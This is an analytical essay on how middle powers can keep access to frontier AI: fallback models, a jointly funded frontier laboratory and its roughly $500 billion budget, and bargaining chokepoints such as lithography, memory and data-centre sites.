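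Japan's Noetra project shows that a country can develop its own models and still depend on foreign chips. The project has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing Japanese models for robots and industrial machines. Brookings notes that the project's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Brookings suggests shared stockpiles of advanced chips, more support for Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and chips designed for running models in industry. These measures would not close the gap in frontier compute, but they would make it harder for one supplier to halt essential services.

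Keeping data centres at home also carries a risk, because a country with one large site gives an attacker a single target. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres. A second site abroad might be safer from such an attack but would put part of the system under another government's law.

### A tax office loses its model overnight

Suppose a national tax office uses an American model to read letters and forms, draft replies and flag suspicious returns. At 11 pm, the developer obeys an order to stop serving the country, and every request fails. The office can open at 8 am only if its engineers prepared a replacement months earlier.

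A country that could lose access to a foreign AI model needs a gateway, a single piece of software through which every request to the model passes. If access is cut off, the country can then redirect all requests to a replacement model by changing one setting instead of rewriting dozens of programs overnight. It also needs the replacement's weights on its own storage. Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading open models, is an American company, so a plan to download the weights after the cut-off might fail too.

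The number of servers a tax office needs depends on how long the work can wait. Suppose the office processes 200,000 documents a day, each of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is a billion tokens a day. If tests show that one server handles 3,000 tokens a second, four servers running around the clock can barely keep up. Finishing everything within an eight-hour working day would take twelve. The office could buy five, use them for urgent questions during the day, and leave most letters for the night. These figures are invented, but a real tax office could work out its own from a week of records.

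A replacement model also responds differently to the same instructions. Staff should rewrite the instructions in advance and test them on several thousand old cases with known correct outcomes. The test might show that the new model reads forms almost as well but misses too many fraudulent returns. The office could then leave the model's fraud detection off and go back to its old selection rules for a few weeks while refunds continue. Lawyers must approve the model's licence and its use of taxpayers' data beforehand, and someone must have the authority to order the switch at any hour without waiting for the minister.

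Hidden dependencies on American services could make these preparations fail. The replacement might run in the same American cloud as the original, or staff might log in through an American identity service. Document software bought from a local company might send text to an American model. Disconnecting the American services for a day twice a year would reveal most of these connections, including some that a list of suppliers would miss.

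Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends setting aside money and agreeing on substitute suppliers in advance, so that a government can replace a provider quickly. It also recommends that public contracts require systems that work with several vendors. The survey in Mozilla's report supports this emphasis on operations. Of the 1,411 developers surveyed, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models and 24% named maintenance, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

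On the night of the switch, on-call engineers would load the model, run a few hundred test cases and send it a small share of the real work before giving it the rest. A hospital would need the same preparations and a stricter rule about which tasks return to doctors, because a mistake in summarizing a patient's drugs can harm the patient before anyone notices.

### Does self-reliance lead to decline?

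Brookings proposes that middle powers go well beyond emergency fallbacks. Under its plan for "modular sovereignty", they would jointly fund projects that need scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, and each country would control its own applications. Governments would also commit part of their purchasing to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU's current plan for AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion in public money. Brookings would concentrate these purchases on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where control of the supplier matters more than price. It estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that the most plausible European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions.

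Chatham House describes a more selective approach it calls hedging, in which a country combines products from several foreign suppliers and builds real independence only in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services. Hedging needs skilled staff and costs more to run than a single supplier's system, and it may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious.

Leicht expects even a limited preference for domestic AI to spread. A government first tells its own offices to buy local models, then restricts American ones to make the local models profitable. The country's companies have to use worse AI and lose customers abroad, so they ask for protection as well. Each round of protection makes reopening the economy more painful, because the rest of the world has moved further ahead. The country might still grow richer, but its share of the world economy and its influence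 abroad would keep shrinking.

Leicht argues that Taiwan and South Korea, which protected young industries and later competed successfully, are a poor precedent for today's middle powers. He says the two countries were growing faster than the outside world, whereas today's middle powers have ageing populations and would be shutting themselves off from economies that were accelerating. He recommends compute-for-access deals, in which countries offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the related claim that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

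The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this advice. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), a response to a related proposal by Leicht, she argues that tying Europe's industry to American AI companies is "a recipe for further capture". Leicht thinks Washington would hesitate to break a data centre deal because the United States would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. The loss would be real, but the government issued the June order against Anthropic even though that order also hurt American companies and their customers.

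Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving and comes to dominate the economy. If open models stay three months behind the frontier and progress does not speed up, most companies would lose little by using them, and the spiral might never start. If the gap grows, both protection and being cut off become more expensive, which strengthens the case both for and against protection.

A tested fallback avoids most of Leicht's objection, because a country can keep it ready without relying on it for most daily work. The tax office can use the best American model, pay for a few servers to run the fallback, and rehearse switching to it in case it loses access. It should send the fallback perhaps a twentieth of its daily work, since staff soon forget how to run a system they never use. The economy as a whole would still have the best AI available.

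The objection applies more strongly to Brookings' purchasing commitments, because hospitals and power companies would use the protected products every day. The Brookings proposal would reduce the cost by letting the coalition use American or Chinese open models wherever this was cheap and secure. Governments could also limit the commitments to a few years and regularly compare the protected products with the best foreign ones. If the protected products kept falling further behind, governments could return to foreign models for daily work and keep the domestic ones as a reserve.

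## Building a frontier model together

A country that relied on a tested fallback could keep its tax office open, but it would still be months behind in cyber defence and unable to automate AI research. To catch up, it would need a frontier model that no foreign government could switch off. No middle power can afford to build one alone, so the detailed proposals are for groups of countries.

The two fullest proposals are the Blueprint for a multinational partnership and *The Moonshot*. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published the Blueprint in November 2025. Leicht published *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after the US order against Anthropic, and estimated that a serious joint attempt to build a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that the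 plan would never work. He still prefers that middle powers rely on American AI and adapt it well, as he and Ball recommended in February.

### Two designs

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI. They adapted the comparison from Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) and added the last row.

| Way to get frontier AI | How good is the AI? | Who controls it? | Cost |
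|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Near the frontier while access lasts | The supplier and its government | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | Behind, and the gap could grow | Partly the user | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly the country, perhaps with foreign owners | High for each country |
| Join a multinational partnership | At the frontier, if members pool enough | The members together | Shared |

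The comparison makes the partnership look better than it should, because it sets a plan against three things that already exist. But national champions have indeed struggled. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Brookings. The Korean models are also not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. France's Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for money and customers.

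The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the Blueprint, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries can therefore share the cost of training and then run the finished model on their own machines. They can also share the cost of data. Most training text is public, but experts have to write and label the most valuable examples, and companies usually keep those private. The partnership would also try to bring home researchers who have moved abroad by offering good salaries, large computers and a public purpose.

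Abecassis and colleagues want the project to have fewer main sites than member countries, so that enough talented people work in the same place. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive access in proportion to their contributions. Governments would supervise, but appointed managers would run the project without waiting for every member to agree. The founders would decide whether to license the model to members, run it centrally or publish it. Running it centrally would make the other members depend on the host country, while giving every member a copy would let a member that later turns authoritarian keep a frontier model.

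Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington. The members would fund a company organised like an American AI laboratory, with about seven founders whom researchers already respect. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not their management, because he thinks top researchers see those companies as failures. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial or similar rank. The czars and their staff would handle all contact between the company and the governments, explaining technical choices to politicians and political limits to engineers. Members would commit most of their contribution irrevocably to discourage defection.

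Leicht expects a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. This is optimistic, given that he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes a podcast on AI, that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, so the company would have to do most of its early work on rented chips. Europe 2031 forecasts an even longer wait of four or five years for most new capacity.

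The two designs are organised similarly but differ on what counts as success. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a partnership that missed the frontier would still benefit its members by attracting researchers, building datasets and strengthening their AI industries. Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier is not worth pursuing as protection against a cut-off, which is the main reason his version costs so much more.

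### The $500 billion budget

Leicht gives his estimates in the course of the essay and warns that some could be far off. Put together, they look like this:

| Item | $ billion | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | 80 | Cheaper electricity, and payments to host regions and people harmed by the project |
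| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, and compensation for shares they give up |
| Buying AI companies | 25 | Roughly half the sector in member countries |
| Rented computing | 25 | Public supercomputers and commercial rentals until the new centres open |
| Grid and power stations | 10 | New generating capacity and connections |
| Electricity | 3 | Running the data centres |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding agents for the first 18 months |
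| **Total** | **486–511** | |

The total matches his round figure, but some of the individual estimates are weak. The parts of the staff budget add up to $62.5 billion, including $10 billion for 150 senior researchers. At his stated pay of $5–8 million a year, those researchers would cost only $3–4.8 billion over four years. The $3 billion for electricity also looks too low, since data centres drawing 5.5 gigawatts would use it up in about a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. The $25 billion for renting looks more reasonable, as it would cover 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for a large cluster belonging to its rival xAI.

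AI companies have become more expensive since June. The merger of Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha valued the combined company at about $20 billion, and Mistral raised money in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Buying the merged company and Mistral would cost about $45 billion. The $25 billion budget would pay for half of that and leave only about $2.5 billion for smaller companies.

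None of these corrections changes the total much, but construction overruns could. If the chips and data centres cost 30% more than planned, the increase would exceed the cost of the whole political package. The budget also omits damage from American tariffs or other retaliation. Leicht said in the summer that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion, which would bring the total to about $600 billion now.

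The EU, Canada and Australia could afford to spend $125 billion a year on a frontier model, which is about half a percent of their combined output. By comparison, five American companies may invest over $700 billion in 2026. But the spending would be hard to authorise. Brookings notes that every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget, and that the EU is due to start repaying its pandemic recovery debt in 2028.

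### Can clever design replace scale?

Abecassis and colleagues project much smaller sums. They estimate that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They started from the costs of two xAI models and assumed that past growth would continue, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. They repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method is unreliable, and cite a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that runs would already cost $5–10 billion in 2026.

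Leicht budgets about 14 times the price of that 2028 cluster for chips and data centres. Part of the difference is that the Blueprint's figures cover one training run or one cluster, while a laboratory needs several of both, plus thousands of experiments, to stay at the frontier.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the partnership could compete with fewer resources. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it could by using them well, and give DeepSeek and Mistral as examples. They want the partnership to bet on new methods, especially for reasoning and reliability, where companies in a commercial race may invest too little. Leicht replies that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and leave out earlier experiments, later training and the chips that run a laboratory's own coding agents. He also thinks that a fundamentally better method, if anyone finds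 one, will probably come from a laboratory with more chips and researchers than the partnership.

DeepSeek and Mistral only partly support the Blueprint's case for a joint frontier model. The Blueprint describes their models as "below but comparable to" the frontier, so they show that a laboratory can get close with less money, but not that it can catch up. Meta has struggled to reach the frontier despite having abundant chips and data, which the Blueprint attributes partly to a shortage of leading researchers. A coalition could spend the full $500 billion and still have the same problem.

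Evidence from late 2026 supports each side on a different point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Leicht's 3 million chips, working at 40% of their rated speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about ten hours. A coalition therefore needs far fewer than 3 million chips for the training run itself.

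But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Leicht makes a similar argument. The most useful missing number is the ratio of the compute Anthropic uses for experiments to the compute it uses for a final training run. If the ratio is ten, the partnership could manage with a fraction of Leicht's chips, but if it is several hundred, his estimate looks reasonable. Even with half the chips and no political package, his budget would be about $275 billion.

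In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This greatly helps a country that needs a fallback, because it makes last year's abilities cheap. It helps a laboratory trying to match the leaders much less, because the leaders get the same savings and spend them on better models.

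### The dispute over fast followers

A cheaper alternative would be a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier by reproducing what the leaders have done. Leicht thinks such a company would be of little use to a middle power whether or not Washington restricts access to the best models. If it does, the follower can no longer study those models or train on their answers, and a second-best model is poor protection against whoever has the best one. If it doesn't, importing the models is cheaper than reproducing them.

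He told 80,000 Hours that people use the term for two things. Some mean a laboratory that does all its own research but is slower than the leaders, which would cost nearly as much as a frontier laboratory and have little to sell. Others mean a laboratory that learns from the leaders' released models, which works only while those models stay public.

Abecassis and colleagues also reject fast-following for the coalition. They expect security agencies to block the release of the most dangerous open models and the leaders' profits to pay for a growing advantage. They point out that an economy running on older AI loses some efficiency every day.

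Leicht assumes that access is either secure or gone, but in June 2026 Fable 5 disappeared for more than two weeks and then came back. A domestic follower would be useful in an interruption like that, but so would a Chinese open model, which costs almost nothing. The follower's added benefit is protection if Chinese models have hidden faults or China stops releasing them. That could justify support for a company such as Mistral, though hardly hundreds of billions. Leicht partly agrees, since he thinks governments should encourage followers through ordinary economic policy. One of his reasons is that companies could train them on private data they would not want to send abroad.

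Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, suggested presenting a follower model to Washington as a favour, since the world's best open model would no longer be Chinese. Leicht answered that terrorists and hostile states would get each new American capability within about four months, and that American companies would have only that long to sell it. A coalition could meet the security objection by sharing the weights only among its members, but then it would no longer offer the United States an alternative to Chinese open models.

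In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises Leicht's essay but fears that its all-or-nothing argument will become an excuse for doing nothing. He would first form a coalition to bargain for access, which needs much the same political agreement as a joint laboratory, and turn it into one only if bargaining failed. He adds that AI might split into many specialised models, in which case a huge investment in one general model would be a mistake. His plan would cost much less to begin, but by Leicht's estimate every six months spent bargaining adds $100 billion to the price of the laboratory.

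### American chips and American coding agents

Either project would at first depend on the United States, the country it was meant to guard against. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that sufficient computing power "means U.S.-produced GPUs", the chips developers use to train most AI. Leicht's company would need 3 million GPUs, more than 100 times as many as Japan has planned for its Noetra project.

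Washington allows some chip sales to China, but Leicht does not expect it to be as generous to a rival laboratory run by allies. One American argument for selling to China is that a ban would push Chinese companies to build better chips. Europe has no comparable industry, so a ban on sales there would leave it without chips. Brookings lists other measures Washington might take, such as stricter conditions in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships.

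Leicht thinks two things could protect the project from a chip ban. Nvidia wants many customers and has influence in Washington, and the coalition supplies machines and materials that chipmakers need. He also told 80,000 Hours that American officials might not take the project seriously until it had most of its chips. A ban would do the most damage early on. Chips already in the coalition's data centres would keep working for years, but the project would fall behind as rivals bought newer ones.

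Coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, already do much of the daily work in American AI laboratories. Leicht notes that Anthropic has restricted the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He proposes buying access from a less cautious company, perhaps OpenAI, and replacing its agents as soon as the project has a usable model of its own. The restrictions would matter more as American companies improved the agents they keep for themselves.

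This obstacle has shrunk somewhat since June because open models are now good enough at coding for the project to start with them. However, Leicht warned that building on Chinese agents would make the project harder. The project would also have to check their code for planted flaws, a burden for a new laboratory that is short of time.

### Moving a laboratory, or its staff

After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in early 2026, some Europeans hoped the company might move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (March 2026), Leicht explained why it would not. Anthropic was about to receive about a million chips from a single Amazon project, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 in total. It also wanted to be the first large AI company on the American stock market. And if it left, the US government could use export controls to cut it off from computers in the United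 States.

He also advised against making a public offer, because Anthropic would have to publicly reject it to avoid looking disloyal, and that would spoil private approaches. He proposed attracting part of a laboratory's work instead, with government contracts, lower taxes, permission to train on copyrighted material and fast approval for data centres. In return, the host country would gain tax revenue and some power to enforce its contracts. If the company withheld its newest model, for example, the host could stop it from using the data centre.

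The June order showed the limits of that power. Anthropic obeyed its own government within hours, so a threat from a European host would have come too late. Seizing the building would not necessarily have given the host a usable copy of the model. A local data centre helps mainly by giving the company a reason to lobby in Washington.

Researchers are easier to move than companies. Leicht calls hiring them from American laboratories "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because they bring unpublished working methods with them. He thinks this opportunity may disappear as laboratories split their staff into separate teams that share less with each other.

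High pay alone may not attract the best researchers. Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman, and at least seven people reportedly accepted offers (Harvard Program on Negotiation, *Employment Negotiations*). Altman said his best people stayed, though he had an interest in saying so. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that keeping researchers is almost as hard as hiring them, even with enormous pay and computing resources. Lilian Weng, for example, recently left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Researchers' willingness to move would help a new laboratory recruit, but it would also make the $65 billion staff budget a risky investment. Contracts that pay most of the money after three or four years would reduce the risk.

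### What Airbus and CERN can teach

Supporters of a joint laboratory often compare it to Airbus. European governments created the aircraft maker because no single European company could compete with Boeing, and Public AI points out that it is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. The comparison holds even if the laboratory buys an essential component from the United States, since the first Airbus, the A300, flew with American engines. Leicht also borrows Airbus's ownership model, in which taxpayers carry the early risk and own a valuable company if the project succeeds.

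A joint AI project would have to move faster than Airbus did. Airbus delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in yearly deliveries until 2003. It had time to learn from weak early sales because airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, but an AI model loses much of its value within a year.

Members of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and Abecassis and colleagues suggest a similar rule for contributions. But CERN publishes its discoveries and doesn't compete for customers, while a frontier AI laboratory depends on trade secrets, which are hard to keep when a dozen governments send staff and expect results in return. CERN also took 14 years to get the Large Hadron Collider running, from its council's approval in 1994 to the machine's start in 2008.

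### What governments and companies have begun

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their merger agreement on 16 September 2026. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power from its cloud business. It is also building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. The deal still needs regulatory approval.

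The merger joins companies from two of the countries Leicht would start with, but it is a business deal with a different aim. Cohere sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers, and has annual recurring revenue of $240 million. 中财网 reports that Aleph Alpha has given up developing frontier models and now makes software for using AI.

The EU is moving more slowly on computing. The Blueprint counted on five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the European Commission did not invite bids until 30 July 2026, for up to seven centres costing €30 billion in total. Only about €1 billion was committed at that point, and the chips will be American, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which outside experts wrote without government or company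 funding, proposes a much larger expansion. Its target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Europe has roughly 5% today.

The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. It combines public computing (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026) with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). The laboratory will be non-profit and will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

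EFAI will have 100 million chip-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news article. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with Leicht's 3 million. A single training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all 11,400 for roughly four to eight months, depending on the type of chip, leaving none for experiments.

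EFAI therefore resembles a very small version of the Blueprint, with pooled public computing and a bet on new methods. It costs about a four-hundredth as much as Leicht's proposal, and he had complained in June that EU institutions turn large ambitions into underfunded basic research. Small projects do sometimes find important ideas, but the seven governments would need many more chips to turn a new idea into a frontier model and keep improving it.

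Time is also short. An EU envoy said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027. By then, four to seven of those months would have passed.

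## What middle powers can bargain with

A joint laboratory would need years to reach the frontier, and its members would depend on American models in the meantime. To keep their access to these models, the members need to offer something that Washington or the AI companies would miss. Most proposals start with chokepoints, which are inputs to AI that so few suppliers can provide that withholding them hurts.

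A simple bargaining model shows what makes a chokepoint valuable. Suppose an ally and the United States could produce benefits worth V by cooperating. Without a deal, the ally would get A and the United States would get U. If they split the gains from cooperation equally, the ally ends up with (V + A − U)/2. With V = 100, A = 10 and U = 60, it gets 25. It could raise this to 35 by improving its fallback by 20, for instance with better open models, or by controlling an input whose loss would worsen the American fallback by 20. Real governments rarely split gains equally, but an ally can still get a better deal in these two ways.

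### Eight sources of leverage

The replacement times below are rough judgements, based on how long similar machines and factories have taken to develop.

| Source | Who controls it | Time to replace | What the United States could do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | ASML, under Dutch export licences | 10 years or more | Withhold American parts |
| Taiwanese fabrication | TSMC | 5–10 years | Delay weapons, or cast doubt on its protection |
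| Korean memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | 3–5 years | Expand the American maker, Micron; refuse licences |
| Japanese materials and equipment | Tokyo Electron, state-backed JSR and others | 1–3 years for materials, longer for machines | Tariffs, or pressure over defence |
| Data centre sites and power | Host governments; American companies own most of the chips | About 2 years | Stop chip exports |
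| Markets | Governments and regulators | Months, while computing is scarce | Tariffs on cars and other exports |
| Capital | Pension funds, state funds and banks | Months to years | Freeze or restrict investments |
| Industrial data | Mostly private manufacturers | Unknown | Collect data in American factories, or buy foreign ones |

The Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. ASML has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government stopped licensing the sale in 2019 under American pressure. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, and that people close to the project expected working chips around 2030. The United States would have a head start on building its own, since ASML makes the light sources in San Diego, but the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany.

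ASML's monopoly on EUV machines has brought the Netherlands little influence. guywj argues that it mainly attracted American pressure, because Washington can escalate in security, finance and trade. Brookings notes that the foreign direct product rules also let the US Commerce Department control some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Washington can use these rules to block ASML's sales to China, but not to force ASML to serve an American customer. It could also withhold the light sources ASML needs, which would stop the company from building new EUV machines for anyone.

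The Dutch record covers only cases in which Washington made the demands. No Dutch government has threatened to withhold chipmaking machines from the American AI industry, and such a threat would be hard to direct at the United States alone. Most American AI chips are made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would first have to stop supplying Taiwan.

Taiwan could act faster by withholding finished chips. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so moving most of the company's output would take many years. But Taiwan needs American weapons, and probably American help if China attacks, so it is the least likely of these countries to carry out such a threat.

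Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, so if Korean supply stopped, production of new chips would halt as soon as stocks ran out. Micron would expand to fill the gap. The United States could also refuse licences for the American equipment in Korean companies' Chinese factories, or threaten to withdraw its 28,500 troops from South Korea.

Japan has already used materials against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Korean factories kept running, partly because they found other suppliers, including one in Belgium for photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its makers of hydrogen fluoride, another of the three chemicals, had lost much of their Korean business.

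China had more success against the United States in 2025 with rare earths, metals that it refines for most of the world. It restricted exports in April, and some carmakers stopped production within weeks because factories use rare-earth magnets continuously and had few in stock. Washington relaxed several of its own export restrictions in the following months. Unlike most middle powers, China also doesn't depend on American protection. Besch and Varma suggest in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?* that technological dependence may overtake security as Washington's greatest leverage, so even a Europe that could defend itself might remain exposed.

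guywj wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints to make retaliation harder. The investor Judith Dada sketched such a pool in the Economist after the June order against Anthropic, adding Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent to the chip inputs. The United States could still offer one member a private deal. It has also brought many of the same countries into Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France at first opposed it. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, thinks the politics and policies needed to make the initiative last are not yet in place, so members may still be able to ask for guaranteed access in return for their minerals and machines.

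### Markets, money and factories

The European Union has long relied on the size of its market to make technology companies accept costly rules. Leicht says this has lately started to fail. This leverage is especially weak while computing capacity is scarce, because an AI company that leaves Europe can sell the same capacity to someone else.

AI companies need huge sums of money. Anthropic signed $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Allies have money to offer, and Norway's state fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. But investors can demand the most before they pay. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Australia's Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC will finance and own new data centres for Anthropic in the United States.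 They will have less bargaining power once the centres are built, because they cannot move them out of the country and American law applies to them.

Leicht argues that factories give middle powers bargaining power because AI multiplies the value of whatever industry it works with. If AI made factories five times as productive, an ally's factories would add five times as much to American strength. In a close race with China, Washington would then have a strong reason to keep its allies supplied with AI.

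European governments have begun to act on this idea. The European Commission is now betting on industrial uses of AI instead of its own top models, according to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Germany signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia in October on AI for industrial machines (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). Siemens is also betting heavily on industrial AI, and *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) presents manufacturers' data as a possible European edge. However, companies own most of this data, and a government cannot easily stop them from selling it.

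### New machines and installed machines

An embargo on new lithography machines works slowly, because chipmakers can keep using the ones they have. Suppose they own 100 machines and had planned to add 20 a year. A year after sales stop, they have 100 instead of 120, or 17% less capacity than planned. They could still make all the AI chips they wanted by making fewer chips for phones. A new machine also takes months to install and test, and a wafer takes about three more months to pass through the factory, so the embargo would barely affect chip supplies in its first year.

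Stopping service would do damage much sooner. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, a process that gradually dirties the mirrors and wears out parts. ASML's engineers replace these parts, often inside the customer's factory. If, for illustration, 5% of the working machines failed each month without this service, 74 of every 100 would still run after six months and 54 after a year. Chipmakers could slow the decline by stockpiling parts or taking them from broken machines. ASML may also have a faster method. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

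Stopping service is also far more hostile, since it ruins equipment that customers have already paid for. Washington could order ASML's American staff to keep working, and every chipmaker in the world would start looking for another supplier. A government might threaten this in response to a complete cut-off from AI, but probably not in response to a two-month delay.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

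An ally that supplies an input keeps its leverage only if the great power would need longer to replace that input than to reach a decisive lead. If the great power can find a substitute sooner, it can ignore the ally for the rest of the race. An embargo must also start to hurt before the race is over.

If the United States were three years from a decisive AI lead, lithography and Taiwanese fabrication would remain irreplaceable throughout that period, and Korean memory probably would too. The United States might find substitutes for allies' materials and data centre sites. Allies would have to stop selling new lithography machines almost immediately, because an embargo that began in the third year would have little effect before the race ended. Withholding memory or machine servicing would still work in the third year.

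If the decisive lead is ten years away, only the lithography chokepoint might last, and even that is doubtful. American companies would have a decade to develop a substitute, and AI could help them. If AI halved the time needed, a ten-year monopoly would end after five. The sooner the lead arrives, therefore, the more chokepoints will remain, but the less time allies will have to agree on using them.

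An open threat may also encourage Washington to start building substitutes. Leicht advises countries to negotiate early because terms will worsen as AI grows more important. In the ten-year case, they should trade temporary leverage for things they can keep, such as copies of model weights or computing centres they control.

### Trading data centres for access

Leicht described to 80,000 Hours how a compute-for-access deal could work:

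1. The government finds a site with enough electricity and promises quick permits. Leicht thinks a gigawatt within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal.
2. It negotiates with the AI company, which ideally pays for the centre.
3. The company promises commercial parity, meaning that any model on general sale in the United States also goes on sale in the host country.
4. If Washington plans to restrict foreign access, the company lobbies for an exemption, because it doesn't want to break the contract and lose the computing.
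5. For restricted models like Mythos, the host's companies and agencies also meet security standards, probably set by Washington, including limits on ties to China.

Leicht prefers that middle powers make deals with companies, because Washington can bring unrelated disputes into an agreement between governments. In December 2025, for example, it brought up food safety standards in talks on its technology deal with Britain. But companies can back out too. OpenAI retreated from its plan for a British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

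A host country's bargaining power depends mainly on how quickly it can get a data centre running. *The Compute Coalition* models a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million, mostly because income arrives later, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a country that could open a one-gigawatt site a year before any rival location could ask for concessions worth up to about $5.5 billion.

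Few allies have that advantage. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are uncertain estimates from public data, but Germany would clearly be asking a company for both a favour and a longer wait. Finland and Canada are better placed, and would overtake the United States in the model if American projects were delayed by a year. Local opposition that delays American data centres could therefore help allied hosts, and faster permits would help them more than subsidies would.

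Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could gain influence like an OPEC member's if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But unlike Saudi Arabia, which owns its oil, a country that hosts data centers usually doesn't own the chips in them. The host could cut the power, and while computing is scarce, the company that owns the chips would struggle to replace the capacity for about two years. The host would also lose the service and probably all future investment.

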